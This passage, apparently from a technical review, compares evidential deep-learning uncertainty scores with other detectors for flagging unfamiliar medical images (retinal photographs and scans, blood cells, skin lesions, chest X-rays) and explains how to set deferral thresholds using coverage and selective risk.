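The threshold also flagged many correct diagnoses. UIOS correctly diagnosed but still flagged 30.09% of the early and ambiguous photographs, and these made up nearly two-thirds of the flags on that set. It did the same for 15.40% of the public collection and 8.06% of the ordinary test photographs, where more than four in five flags were on correct diagnoses. Wang and colleagues list the extra work this creates for clinicians as a limitation.

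### Why atypical cases look like new diseases

UIOS compares a single total with a single threshold of 69 units. A cross-sectional scan of the retina lacks the round disc, branching vessels and coloured background of a fundus photograph, so most of the features that produced evidence in training are missing. A fundus photograph of a disease absent from the training data still has these features and may also contain lesions that resemble those of a disease in the training data, so its total tends to be higher and sometimes passes the threshold. An early case of a disease in the training data has the usual features but only part of the expected lesion, so its total can fall on either side of the threshold.

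The flagged shares give a rough measure of the overlap. A single threshold gives one point on the ROC curve, and joining that point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an approximate AUROC. This is 0.88 for distinguishing untrained diseases from ordinary test photographs and 0.70 for distinguishing them from early and ambiguous cases of trained diseases. Full curves would probably give somewhat higher values, but the gap between the two comparisons is large.

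How much the overlap matters depends on how a hospital uses the flags. Wang and colleagues compare UIOS to a junior ophthalmologist, who first learns the typical signs of common diseases and asks a senior colleague about anything else. A junior doctor should ask about both an odd case of glaucoma and a disease not yet studied, so the overlap is harmless when flags are used only to decide which cases a clinician should review. It becomes a problem if the hospital treats a flag as a sign of a new disease, or uses the rate of flags to check whether its patients have changed, because a run of early cases of known diseases could raise that rate as much as a new condition would.

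More atypical examples would help, but they are difficult to collect. *Survey of trustworthy medical image analysis methods based on evidential deep learning* lists scarcity, heterogeneity and imbalance as the three main challenges of clinical data. All three apply to atypical cases, because each unusual form of a disease has few examples, those examples differ from one another, and typical cases outnumber them.

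### When the wrong kind of image looks familiar

A 2026 experiment contradicts the UIOS results, which suggest that images of the wrong type are easy to detect. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* tested its method, VI-EDL, on MedMNIST, a set of medical image collections reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The familiar images were microscope pictures of eight types of normal blood cell. The unfamiliar images, all of which a haematologist would reject at a glance, were slides of bowel tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, images of kidney cells, and crops of abdominal organs from CT scans.

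| Method | Accuracy on blood cells | AUROC, bowel tissue | AUROC, kidney cells | AUROC, CT organs | Average false positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 96% |
| Ensemble of five | 90.2% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 94% |
| Standard evidential network | 82.7% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 97% |
| Re-EDL | 86.0% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 89.2% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 90% |
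| VI-EDL | 89.7% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 37% |

The standard evidential network was worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar images on all three sets. An AUROC of 0.15 means that a random blood cell image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CT image 85% of the time. A developer could reverse the score, but would only know to do so after seeing it fail on CT images.

VI-EDL, which limits evidence through a penalty on all classes and a cosine-based final layer, had an average AUROC of 0.75, against 0.30 for the standard network. The gain is large, but 0.75 is modest for such different images. For kidney cells, an AUROC of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 25% are possible together only if about a quarter of one group of images ranks on the wrong side of most of the other group. The ranking therefore seems to fail badly for a minority of images and work well for the rest.

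The paper's explanation concerns the size of the features that the network extracts. An ordinary final layer computes the raw score for a class as

$$z_k = \lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the image's feature vector, $\lVert w_k \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector for class *k*, and $\cos\theta_k$ measures how well the two directions match. Suppose the weight vector has length 1. An image with features of length 10 and a good match of 0.5 has a raw score of 5. An image with features of length 40 and a poor match of 0.2 has a raw score of 8, and so gets more evidence for a class that it resembles less.

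Medical images may produce large features because staining, scanner artefacts and complex tissue can overstimulate the network's filters. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and supports it by comparing the features of one everyday photograph, one blood cell and one bowel slide. The photograph's values cluster in a narrow range, while those of the two medical images have long tails. Three images are little evidence for a general claim. The hypothesis is also incomplete, because the blood cell is a familiar image and its features have a long tail too. For the AUROC to fall below 0.5, unfamiliar images would need even larger features than familiar ones, or features that point closer to a known class.

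The two studies differ in too many ways to settle why wrong image types were easy to detect in one and hard in the other. UIOS used pre-trained weights, images of 256 by 256 pixels and a different loss, and it was far more accurate on its familiar classes. Thumbnails may also remove much of the detail that separates one kind of tissue from another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an evidential classifier will reject the wrong kind of scan, but such images are easy to obtain, so it can test this.

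### Photographs too poor to grade

UIOS flagged most of the unusable photographs without having seen any in training. *Deep Dirichlet uncertainty for unsupervised out-of-distribution detection of eye fundus photographs* (2022) describes an earlier classifier that faced the same task in AIROGS, a challenge with hidden test images. Teams had to detect glaucoma that needs a referral and flag ungradable photographs. The organisers supplied 101,442 fundus photographs, 3,270 of them with referable glaucoma, but no example or definition of an ungradable one.

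The developers trained a two-class evidential network whose loss pulls the evidence for the correct class towards 200 units. To set a threshold, they made ungradable photographs. Glaucoma shows mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so they assumed that a photograph without a visible disc is useless. They used Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which parts of an image most influenced a classification, and covered those parts.

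*u* separated the covered photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 0.905. As a control, the developers flipped the mask vertically so that it usually hid another part of the eye, and the AUROC fell to 0.506. The network therefore responded to the loss of the disc and hardly at all to the blank patch itself. However, the test is somewhat circular because the mask hid the region the network relied on most.

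The hidden test set of about 11,000 photographs included real ungradable ones, and the AUROC on this set was 0.90. The network's yes-or-no decisions were less accurate. Their agreement with the graders' decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, compared with 0.69 on the developers' own covered photographs. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The developers derived two candidate thresholds, 0.13 and 0.35, from the covered photographs and chose 0.35 after trying both on a preliminary portion of the hidden set. Real ungradable photographs therefore influenced the final rule, if only through the scores the contest returned.

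An otherwise identical softmax network ranked the covered photographs almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.88 against the evidential network's 0.90, but its kappa was only 0.58. The evidential network's scores formed two clearer groups, which made it easier to place a threshold between them.

The six example photographs in the paper suggest why the rankings were so close. With two classes, *u* can be at most 2(1 − *c*), where *c* is the confidence. In five of the six, *u* is within about 0.01 of this maximum, so ranking them by *u* gives much the same order as ranking them by confidence. A blurred photograph that the network classified correctly has a confidence of 0.98 and a *u* of 0.04, and one with an overexposed disc has 0.78 and 0.43. The remaining photograph showed an uncommon form of glaucoma, which the network misclassified as healthy with a confidence of 0.72. Its *u* was 0.51, above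 the threshold of 0.35, so the patient would have been referred to a specialist.

In a more controlled test, Hasan and colleagues artificially damaged their 3,242 blood-smear images at three strengths and examined whether uncertainty identified the classifier's errors. They did not test whether it separated damaged images from intact ones. On the undamaged images, a softmax network had the best average AUROC for detecting errors, but all four methods were more than 99.8% accurate, so that comparison rests on at most about six errors per run. On the damaged images, the best method depended on the type of damage and the measure, and none of 390 paired comparisons was statistically significant.

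### Unseen appearances of COVID-19

Khosravi, Faghani and Ashraf-Ganjouei (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in COVID-19 Detection Using Evidential Deep Learning*, trained an evidential network to recognise the typical appearance of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. They then tested it on X-rays from two groups that were not in the training data, one with an indeterminate appearance and one with an atypical appearance. The UIOS test on early and ambiguous cases, which came a year later, was similar.

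| X-rays | Median *u* |
|---|---|
| Typical COVID-19, seen in training | 0.07 |
| Normal, seen in training | 0.25 |
| Indeterminate, unseen | 0.32 |
| Atypical, unseen | 0.35 |

The median scores are in the right order, but the gap between normal X-rays and the unseen groups is small. A threshold of 0.25 would flag more than half of the X-rays in each unseen group, along with half of the normal ones. A threshold of 0.32 would flag fewer normal X-rays but miss half of the indeterminate ones. Medians do not show how widely the scores spread, so they cannot give the exact overlap.

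The higher scores also have two possible causes. The unseen X-rays may have been unfamiliar to the network, or they may have been ambiguous, since radiologists use the label "indeterminate" for appearances that do not settle the diagnosis. Either can lower the evidence, and *u* does not distinguish between them. The network was 88% accurate on a test set containing only familiar types of image, normal and typical X-rays, and was more accurate than the same network with an ordinary loss.

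### A skin-lesion model without unfamiliar images

Three 2026 studies of evidential classifiers did not include the hardest test, a disease missing from training. The blood cells in the VI-EDL experiment were all normal, and Hasan and colleagues used the same four classes in training and testing. In *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, Mahin and Li (2026) present their model as able to identify out-of-distribution cases safely, but they did not assemble a set of unfamiliar images to test this.

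One network combines a photograph of a skin lesion with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body, and recommends for or against a biopsy. The data were 10,010 records from a public archive, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, of which 1,954 called for a biopsy. In ten rounds of cross-validation, with each patient's images kept together, the network was right in 92.4% of cases and recognised 92.4% of the lesions that needed a biopsy.

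On these familiar images, *u* averaged 0.12 for correct predictions and 0.65 for wrong ones. Referring the most uncertain 10% of cases to a specialist raised accuracy on the rest to 95.1%, and referring 20% raised it to 98.2%. The network made 761 errors in all, so about 320 of them must have been in the most uncertain 10% and about 620 in the most uncertain 20%. With two classes, an average *u* of 0.65 means that average confidence on the wrong predictions was at most 0.68, so a rule based on confidence alone might have found many of the same errors.

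Mahin and Li also report that the model flagged about 89% of low-quality, noisy or ambiguous images for review. Those images came from the same archive as the rest, so the result does not show how the model would treat a skin disease absent from the archive, a photograph from a different type of camera or an image that is not of skin.

These methods rely on the theory that an out-of-distribution image yields less total evidence, and hence a higher uncertainty *u*. Their training loss does not ensure this, and the standard evidential network that assigned more evidence to CT scans than to blood cells had a similar loss.

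The gap matters for patients who are poorly represented in the archive. Mahin and Li note that such collections tend to overrepresent lighter skin, and that benign and malignant lesions can look different on skin types missing from the training images. Lighting and the type of lens used to photograph the lesion also vary between clinics. Mahin and Li call for tests at several centres with a wider range of skin types and equipment. Those tests would show whether *u* rises when the model misdiagnoses the new images, or whether the model makes confident errors on a new group of patients.

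## How the evidential score compares with other detectors

A hospital can look for unfamiliar images without an evidential network by adding a detector to its existing classifier or training a small separate model to reject unsuitable inputs. Retraining a classifier to output *u* makes sense only if *u* finds more of these images than the alternatives, or finds them with fewer resources. Researchers have rarely tested this on medical images. In the most detailed comparison, on cross-sectional scans of the retina, *u* was slightly worse than plain softmax confidence at recognising unseen diseases and much worse than a simple distance measure.

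### The alternatives

Softmax confidence is the usual baseline, and it needs no changes to the classifier.

The energy score is the detector most similar to *u*, because both depend on the overall level of the raw scores. They differ mainly in training, where an evidential loss rewards a high level on familiar images, whereas ordinary training does not constrain the level.

Distance detectors skip the final layer and use the features that feed into it. Developers record the features of the training images and compute how far a new image lies from the nearest class. Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the class's spread. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 among glaucoma images, an image that differs from the class average by 2 is four standard deviations away. If the standard deviation is 5, the same image is 0.4 standard deviations away. Cosine distance compares the directions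 of the feature vectors and ignores their lengths. With two features and a class centre at (3, 4), an image at (6, 8) has a distance of 0 and an image at (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

Outlier exposure adds a few unfamiliar images to the training set. Developers train the network either to assign these images equal probability across the classes or to put them in an extra "reject" class.

### Retinal scans with three diseases held out

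*Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2023) compares an evidential network with all of these methods except the energy score. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces cross-sectional scans of the retina. The classifier had four classes: a normal retina, early or intermediate age-related macular degeneration, and the two late forms of that disease. In the late "wet" form, abnormal blood vessels leak fluid, and in the other, retinal tissue dies.

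The scans came from 2,683 patients in several clinical trials, with 2,343 scans for training and 505 for testing. For near OOD images, Araújo and colleagues used 295 test scans of three held-out diseases: diabetic macular oedema, retinal vein occlusion and Stargardt disease. For far OOD images, they used 216 fundus photographs, which are the wrong kind of image for an OCT classifier.

All the networks classified images from the four classes they were trained on about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.983. They differed much more in how well they detected unfamiliar images.

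| Network and score | AUROC, unseen diseases | AUROC, fundus photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, *u* | 0.647 | 0.644 |
| Evidential, top probability | 0.658 | 0.810 |
| Evidential, cosine distance | 0.817 | 0.996 |
| Softmax, top probability | 0.691 | 0.613 |
| Softmax, Mahalanobis distance | 0.656 | 0.894 |
| Softmax, cosine distance | 0.851 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of 20, entropy | 0.717 | 0.991 |
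| Softmax with a reject class, probability of that class | 0.935 | 0.671 |
| Softmax with a reject class, cosine distance | 0.911 | 0.992 |

On unseen diseases, *u* had the lowest AUROC of the scores that use only a network's outputs. Araújo and colleagues conclude that the evidential approach is more complex than softmax but brings no benefit for this task. Three of the four had built the evidential glaucoma classifier for the AIROGS challenge a year earlier, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result.

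Evidential training did help with the fundus photographs, where the top probability reached 0.810 against 0.613 for softmax. But *u*, from the same network, reached only 0.644. When all the evidence is for one class, *u* and the top probability rank images identically, so the gap shows that the network often spread its evidence over several classes. This probably happened with many of the fundus photographs. Such conflict lowers the top probability but leaves *u* low, so the photographs looked familiar when ranked by *u*.

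Cosine distance did far better on both tests, whether or not the network was evidential. Araújo and colleagues suggest that the final layer discards information useful for detection. The algebra supports this, because the final layer reduces 100 features to four raw scores. The features can therefore change in at least 96 independent directions without changing any raw score, and a new lesion that changes them only in those directions has no effect on *u*. Mahalanobis distance uses the same features but did worse than cosine distance. Araújo and colleagues think this is because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution within each class, which their features did not follow.

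### What a few example outliers can do

The network with a reject class recognised new scans of the held-out diseases with an AUROC of 0.935 after training on only four scans of each. The AUROC was 0.852 with one scan of each and 0.964 with eight. Adding outliers barely changed the classifier's accuracy on its own four classes.

Part of the reason is specific to these diseases. Among the four trained classes, only wet macular degeneration shows fluid in the retina. A network can therefore learn that fluid means wet macular degeneration and give that diagnosis with little uncertainty to patients with macular oedema or a vein occlusion, whose scans also show fluid. A few examples of either disease correct this rule. Scans of Stargardt disease, which does not produce fluid, did not help the network detect the other two diseases.

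This limits how well outlier exposure can detect a disease that the developers have never collected. It works when the new disease resembles one of the examples. The reject-class probability also did poorly on fundus photographs, at 0.671, because the examples included none. Cosine distance on the same network was more dependable, at 0.911 on the held-out diseases and 0.992 on the photographs.

Outlier exposure improved the evidential network too. Training it towards an even split on the example outliers raised the AUROC of *u* on unseen diseases from 0.647 to 0.731. The same training raised the AUROC of the softmax network's entropy score from 0.706 to 0.800, so the evidential network still performed worse.

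The study's test set had only 19 scans of Stargardt disease, but they carry a third of the weight in each AUROC for unseen diseases because each AUROC averages over balanced subsets. The ensemble result comes from a single run. Araújo and colleagues also tested only the standard evidential design, before researchers proposed versions that cap evidence. On the small blood-cell images in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, the capped version detected unfamiliar images much better than the standard one. That paper did not compare the capped version with a distance detector on those images, so it is still unclear whether a capped evidential score could match cosine distance on medical images.

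### A benchmark of 24 detectors

OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, covers more kinds of image but includes only methods that work on an already trained classifier. This excludes evidential networks, which need their own training. The benchmark shows which kinds of information help in medical images, but it has no direct comparison with *u*.

The benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues has 14 datasets in three groups, each built around one classifier. Its test images are graded by how much they differ from the training images.

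| Classifier | Covariate-shifted | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells in tumour slides | Other scanners | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Instruments in gallbladder surgery | Smoke in the picture | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI | Another scanner or MRI setting | Stroke, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

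The comparison ranked 24 detectors by their average AUROC on near OOD images, because missing one of these could most easily lead to a misdiagnosis. Detectors that use only features did best on average in all three groups, with AUROCs of 0.66 on tumour cells, 0.71 on surgery and 0.92 on brain scans. Detectors that use only probabilities or raw scores averaged 0.56, 0.49 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Softmax confidence came 17th with an overall average of 0.53, and the energy score came 22nd with 0.49.

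The energy result is a warning for *u*, but it does not settle the matter, because the classifiers in the benchmark had ordinary training.

The best-scoring detector, with an average of 0.96, combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues caution that this figure may be misleading. On tumour slides, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for most other tumour types, but only 0.72 and 0.74 for the two types that came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training slides. It apparently responded more to the scanner and the stain than to the disease. It also separated the training slides from slides of the same tumour type made on another scanner, with an AUROC of 0.99, so a clinic using it would defer nearly every slide from a new scanner, including those that the classifier could classify correctly.

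The next three detectors averaged between 0.79 and 0.81, mostly because they scored high on the brain scans. On tumour cells, only the winner exceeded 0.66. Far OOD images were not always easier to detect than near OOD images. On surgical videos, the second-ranked detector, ViM, which combines features with raw scores, reached 0.81 on near OOD images but 0.55 on far ones.

Gutbrod and colleagues also compared the ranking with results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the order changed substantially. Detectors based on probabilities or raw scores did better on ImageNet, while detectors based on features did better on medical images. One possible reason is that medical images vary less. The average standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the tumour and surgery images, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet. Medical classifiers also tend to have few classes,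 which may make each class's features cluster more tightly. Gutbrod and colleagues treat this as a starting point for research.

Much of the evidence in favour of the evidential score *u* comes from CIFAR photographs, so the change in the detectors' ranking matters. *u* is based on the network's raw outputs, so a good result on CIFAR may not carry over to a hospital.

Feature distances are not always the better choice, however. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested detectors on everyday photographs and on chest X-rays with some findings held out. Mahalanobis distance did best on the photographs but worse than the softmax baseline in one of the X-ray tests. But *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that Mahalanobis distance consistently beat both energy and softmax scores. A hospital would have to test the particular distance on its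 own images.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured how well the same detectors find both out-of-distribution (OOD) images and wrong diagnoses. They trained one classifier on skin-lesion photographs without rulers and another on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. Test images with a ruler or an annotation counted as OOD.

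| Score | Skin: finds rulers | Skin: finds errors | Ultrasound: finds annotations | Ultrasound: finds errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

These AUROCs are for ResNet-18, and a second network design gave a similar pattern. Mahalanobis distance found the altered images much better, but it was almost useless for finding errors on ultrasound. The energy score reached 0.70 on that task.

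To find out why confidence failed to flag the images with rulers, Anthony and Kamnitsas painted over the ruler or annotation in each of the 478 affected images and reran the classifiers. The mark itself had caused some of the confident diagnoses. A ruler can resemble a pattern that the network associates with a disease, so the network gives that disease a high raw score. The evidential score can fail in the same way, because such a mark would also raise the evidence.

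Some diagnoses were right only when the mark was present. Accepting these cases improves a score's result on a test of error detection, even though the diagnoses could fail if the hospital changes its rulers. Softmax confidence tended to accept them, which makes it look safer than it is. Mahalanobis distance, by contrast, removed many of the marked images, but the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate than before, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

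Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both scores in sequence. They first removed images with a large Mahalanobis distance, then those with low softmax confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer of them depended on the marks, but this method removed more images overall.

They did not test an evidential network. *u* could in principle replace softmax confidence in such a sequence, but no study here has shown that it would do better. Developers can also compute a distance from an evidential network's features in the same pass, as Araújo and colleagues did. In their tests, the distance raised the AUROC on unseen diseases from 0.647 to 0.817. Hospitals that already have an evidential classifier would lose little by adding a distance score.

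### Rejecting the wrong kind of image with simple measurements

A hospital may not need deep learning to detect images of the wrong type. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from the company VUNO, used 61,143 public images to compare a ResNet-18 with a set of decision trees at separating fundus photographs from other medical images. The trees used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the visible area is, whether the corners are dark and how smooth the texture is.

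The trees and the ResNet-18 both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the internal and external test images. Accuracy ranged from 98.5% to 100% for the trees, depending on the image size, and from 99.5% to 100% for the ResNet-18. The non-fundus images included brain MRI, chest X-rays, endoscopy and ultra-wide-field eye photographs. FLAIR's softmax confidence had failed on the ultra-wide-field photographs.

At the smallest image size, leaving out loading time, the ResNet-18 took about 10 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the trees took about 16. With loading included, the trees were faster, at 31 milliseconds against 183, because the ResNet-18 took 173 milliseconds to load the model and the image. A hospital server would load the model only once, so the trees' advantage would be smaller there.

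The stronger argument for the trees is their simplicity, since their measurements are easy to check and they did not need a powerful computer. Both methods also had an easier task than an evidential network does, because they trained on more than 20,000 non-fundus images. The non-fundus images in the external test were ultra-wide-field eye photographs, skin photographs and endoscopy images, and the training collection included all three types. The study therefore does not show how either method would handle a type of image absent from training, such as an everyday photograph.

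Neither method can flag a fundus photograph of an unseen disease, because it is still a fundus photograph. In practice, such a filter would run before the diagnostic classifier and remove brain scans and X-rays, leaving the evidential score *u* to deal with poor photographs, atypical cases and unseen diseases.

### What each method costs

An evidential network runs only once per image, so it needs much less computation than methods that run a network repeatedly. On skin-lesion images, *Towards Reliable Medical Image Segmentation by Modeling Evidential Calibrated Uncertainty* (2023) reports a testing time of 0.07 seconds for an evidential network that outlines the lesion, compared with 26.16 seconds for test-time augmentation, which runs the network on several altered copies of each image. The evidential network needed 13.74 billion arithmetic operations, and test-time augmentation needed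 137.34 billion. Because test-time augmentation took more than 370 times as long with only ten times as many operations, most of the gap in time must come from how the software ran.

Softmax confidence, energy scores and most feature distances also need only one pass. Cosine distance adds a comparison with a few stored class centres. An evidential network is no faster than these methods and, unlike them, requires retraining.

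Retraining with an evidential loss produces a new classifier, and the hospital would have to validate its diagnoses again. The OCT classifiers kept their accuracy, but evidential losses can stop a network from learning some of its training images. Adding a detector to an existing classifier usually leaves the classifier's diagnoses unchanged.

The choice also depends on what the hospital can access. A commercial classifier may return only class probabilities, which rules out retraining and feature distances. In that case, Araújo and colleagues recommend using the entropy of the probabilities, at least for unseen diseases. Distance detectors need the network's features and a summary of its training images' features. Some detectors also need unfamiliar images for tuning. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned their detectors on examples from every near OOD dataset in the benchmark, so a hospital without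 such examples should expect weaker results.

### Deliberate changes to an image

Someone can also deliberately alter an image with changes too small to affect its meaning to a person. Sensoy and colleagues reported in 2018 that their evidential network withstood such changes better than earlier methods. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds of Dirichlet-based network, including the evidential one, and found that small changes could make familiar images look unfamiliar to the networks, and vice versa. For the evidential network, the AUPR for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 80% to about 46% under small changes in either direction. Training on altered images made the networks more reliable on familiar images or on unfamiliar ones, but rarely on both. Softmax confidence is also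 vulnerable. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), its AUROC for telling altered images from clean ones was 0.37 at the weakest setting and 0.02 at the strongest. A score based on features reached between 0.89 and 0.94, although the changes were not designed to evade it. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several defences make a classifier harder to fool but worsen its ranking of errors by uncertainty. Their proposed evidential training method, which also penalises changes in the Dirichlet parameters, improved both robustness and error ranking on everyday photographs. None of these tests used medical images, so it is unknown how easily someone could manipulate a diagnostic classifier's score.

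## Turning the uncertainty score into a deferral rule

An AUROC measures how well a score ranks images. A clinic also needs a cut-off to decide whether the classifier or a clinician makes each diagnosis. The usual rule is to use the classifier's diagnosis if the uncertainty score *u* is below a fixed threshold θ, and otherwise to defer the image to a clinician.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of images that the classifier decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate on that share:

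$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{images with } u < \theta}{\text{all images}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong diagnoses with } u < \theta}{\text{images with } u < \theta}$$

Suppose a classifier diagnoses ten photographs, and the clinic sorts them from the lowest *u* to the highest. The sixth, ninth and tenth diagnoses are wrong. Raising θ past one photograph after another gives these values:

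| Coverage | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 17% | 14% | 12.5% | 22% | 30% |

Plotting these pairs gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener. Deferring more images does not always help. Lowering coverage from 80% to 60% raises the selective risk from 12.5% to 17%, because the model's diagnoses of the two extra photographs sent to the clinician were correct.

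The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. In this example, it is the average selective risk over the ten possible coverages, or 0.096. A score that gave the three errors the highest uncertainty would have an AURC of 0.065, and a random order would average 0.30. Because the AURC also depends on how many errors the classifier makes, some researchers subtract the best possible area and report the excess, which is 0.031 here.

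A clinic defers cases at a single threshold, so an uncertainty score that performs well on average across thresholds may not help it. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) compared uncertainty scores for networks that outline blood vessels, skin lesions and bowel polyps. It ranked the scores by AUROC for spotting errors, and again by the share of errors that a reviewer would catch by checking the most uncertain 20%. The two rankings disagreed in four of nine settings.

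### Choosing the threshold

In principle, the cut-off depends on how the harm of a wrong diagnosis compares with the burden of a clinician review. If one wrong diagnosis is as bad as 50 reviews, the clinic should defer every image that the model has more than a 1 in 50 chance of misdiagnosing. This is Chow's rule. Maganti and Gowda point out that every deferral policy implicitly ranks cases by their probability of error.

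The score *u* is not a probability of error. If the class probabilities were accurate, the chance of an error would be one minus the confidence, and Chow's rule would put the threshold on confidence. The photograph with conflicting evidence of 10, 10 and 0 has a *u* of only 0.13, yet by the network's own probabilities its diagnosis is wrong at least 52% of the time. The argument for using *u* is that class probabilities may be unreliable on unfamiliar images. A clinic can use both, deferring an image if *u* is too high or the confidence is too low.

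Developers therefore choose θ from data. For UIOS, Wang and colleagues used a formula that doubles the share of wrong predictions flagged and subtracts the share of right ones flagged. The number of unnecessary reviews this formula accepts for each extra error caught depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose 60 of the 2,008 validation predictions were wrong, about 3%, which is roughly what the F1 score on the test images suggests. Flagging one more percentage point of the wrong predictions (0.6 of an image) then offsets flagging two more points of the right ones (39 images), so the formula favours a lower threshold as long as each extra error caught requires fewer than about 65 unnecessary reviews. With a classifier that was wrong 20% of the time, the limit would be eight. A hospital that adopts the formula also adopts this trade-off, whether or not it suits its staff.

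Two other methods make the choice of θ more explicit. A clinic can estimate what share of images its clinicians have time to read and set θ so that the same share of validation images scores above it. Or it can choose an acceptable error rate and use the highest θ that keeps the selective risk on validation images below that rate.

The threshold can differ between diagnoses. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, tuned cut-offs on held-out X-rays for four findings, using either one cut-off for all four or a separate one for each to allow for differences in how common the findings are. Their network defers an X-ray only if it is uncertain about every finding, so it does not defer one where it is confident there is no oedema but uncertain about effusion. A fundus classifier could have a stricter threshold for "normal"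 than for glaucoma, since a patient with a normal result may not see a doctor.

### A clinic with 1,000 photographs

Suppose a clinic runs UIOS on 1,000 fundus photographs, of which 50 show a disease missing from the training data and 950 show conditions included in it. We can estimate how many photographs UIOS would flag from the rates at which it flagged its test sets, first assuming that the 950 resemble its ordinary test photographs and then that they resemble the early and ambiguous cases.

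| | Ordinary cases | Early and ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained disease, deferred | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Untrained disease, missed | 7 | 7 |
| Trained conditions, deferred | 93 of 950 | 452 of 950 |
| Of these, correctly diagnosed | 77 | 286 |
| All deferred photographs | 136 | 495 |
| Coverage | 86.4% | 50.5% |

The rule does well in the ordinary clinic. Without it, about 70 of the 1,000 diagnoses would be wrong: all 50 for the untrained disease and about 20 for the trained conditions. The threshold flags 16 of those 20 and misses perhaps four, an estimate based on the F1 score of 99.55% on unflagged test photographs. With the rule, about 11 of the 864 automatic diagnoses are wrong, a selective risk of 1.3%.

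The clinic with early and ambiguous cases sends half its photographs to clinicians, but its error rate on the rest is still higher than the ordinary clinic's with no deferral. UIOS had an F1 score of 91.91% on unflagged photographs of this kind, which suggests about 40 errors among the 498 it would decide. Adding the seven missed cases of the untrained disease gives a selective risk (the error rate on the photographs UIOS decides) of about 9%.

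Raising θ reduces clinicians' workload but misses more patients. If a higher threshold in the ordinary clinic deferred 30 of the 50 photographs of the untrained disease and 38 of the others, clinicians would read 68 photographs instead of 136, but 20 patients instead of seven would get a wrong diagnosis without a warning. If a lower threshold deferred 48 of the 50 and 285 of the others, it would catch five more patients than the original threshold, but clinicians would have to read 192 more familiar photographs, or about 38 for each additional patient caught.

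The share of deferred photographs that show the untrained disease also depends on how common that disease is. If only five of the 1,000 photographs showed it, the original threshold would defer about four of those five and 97 familiar ones. Clinicians who found the disease in only one of every 25 flagged photographs might start to skim them.

### Rejecting uncertain chest X-rays

Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues at Siemens Healthineers applied the rule to chest X-rays soon after evidential networks appeared. In *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019), they trained a two-class evidential network for each finding. When the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the system withholds its answer and prints "Do not know for sure; process case manually".

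The test set was 565 X-rays from a US cancer screening trial. Two radiologists reread each X-ray, and the final label was the majority vote of their two readings and the trial's original label.

| Finding | AUROC, all cases | 10% rejected | 25% rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granuloma | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Fibrosis | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Scarring | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
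| Lesion | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Heart abnormality | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

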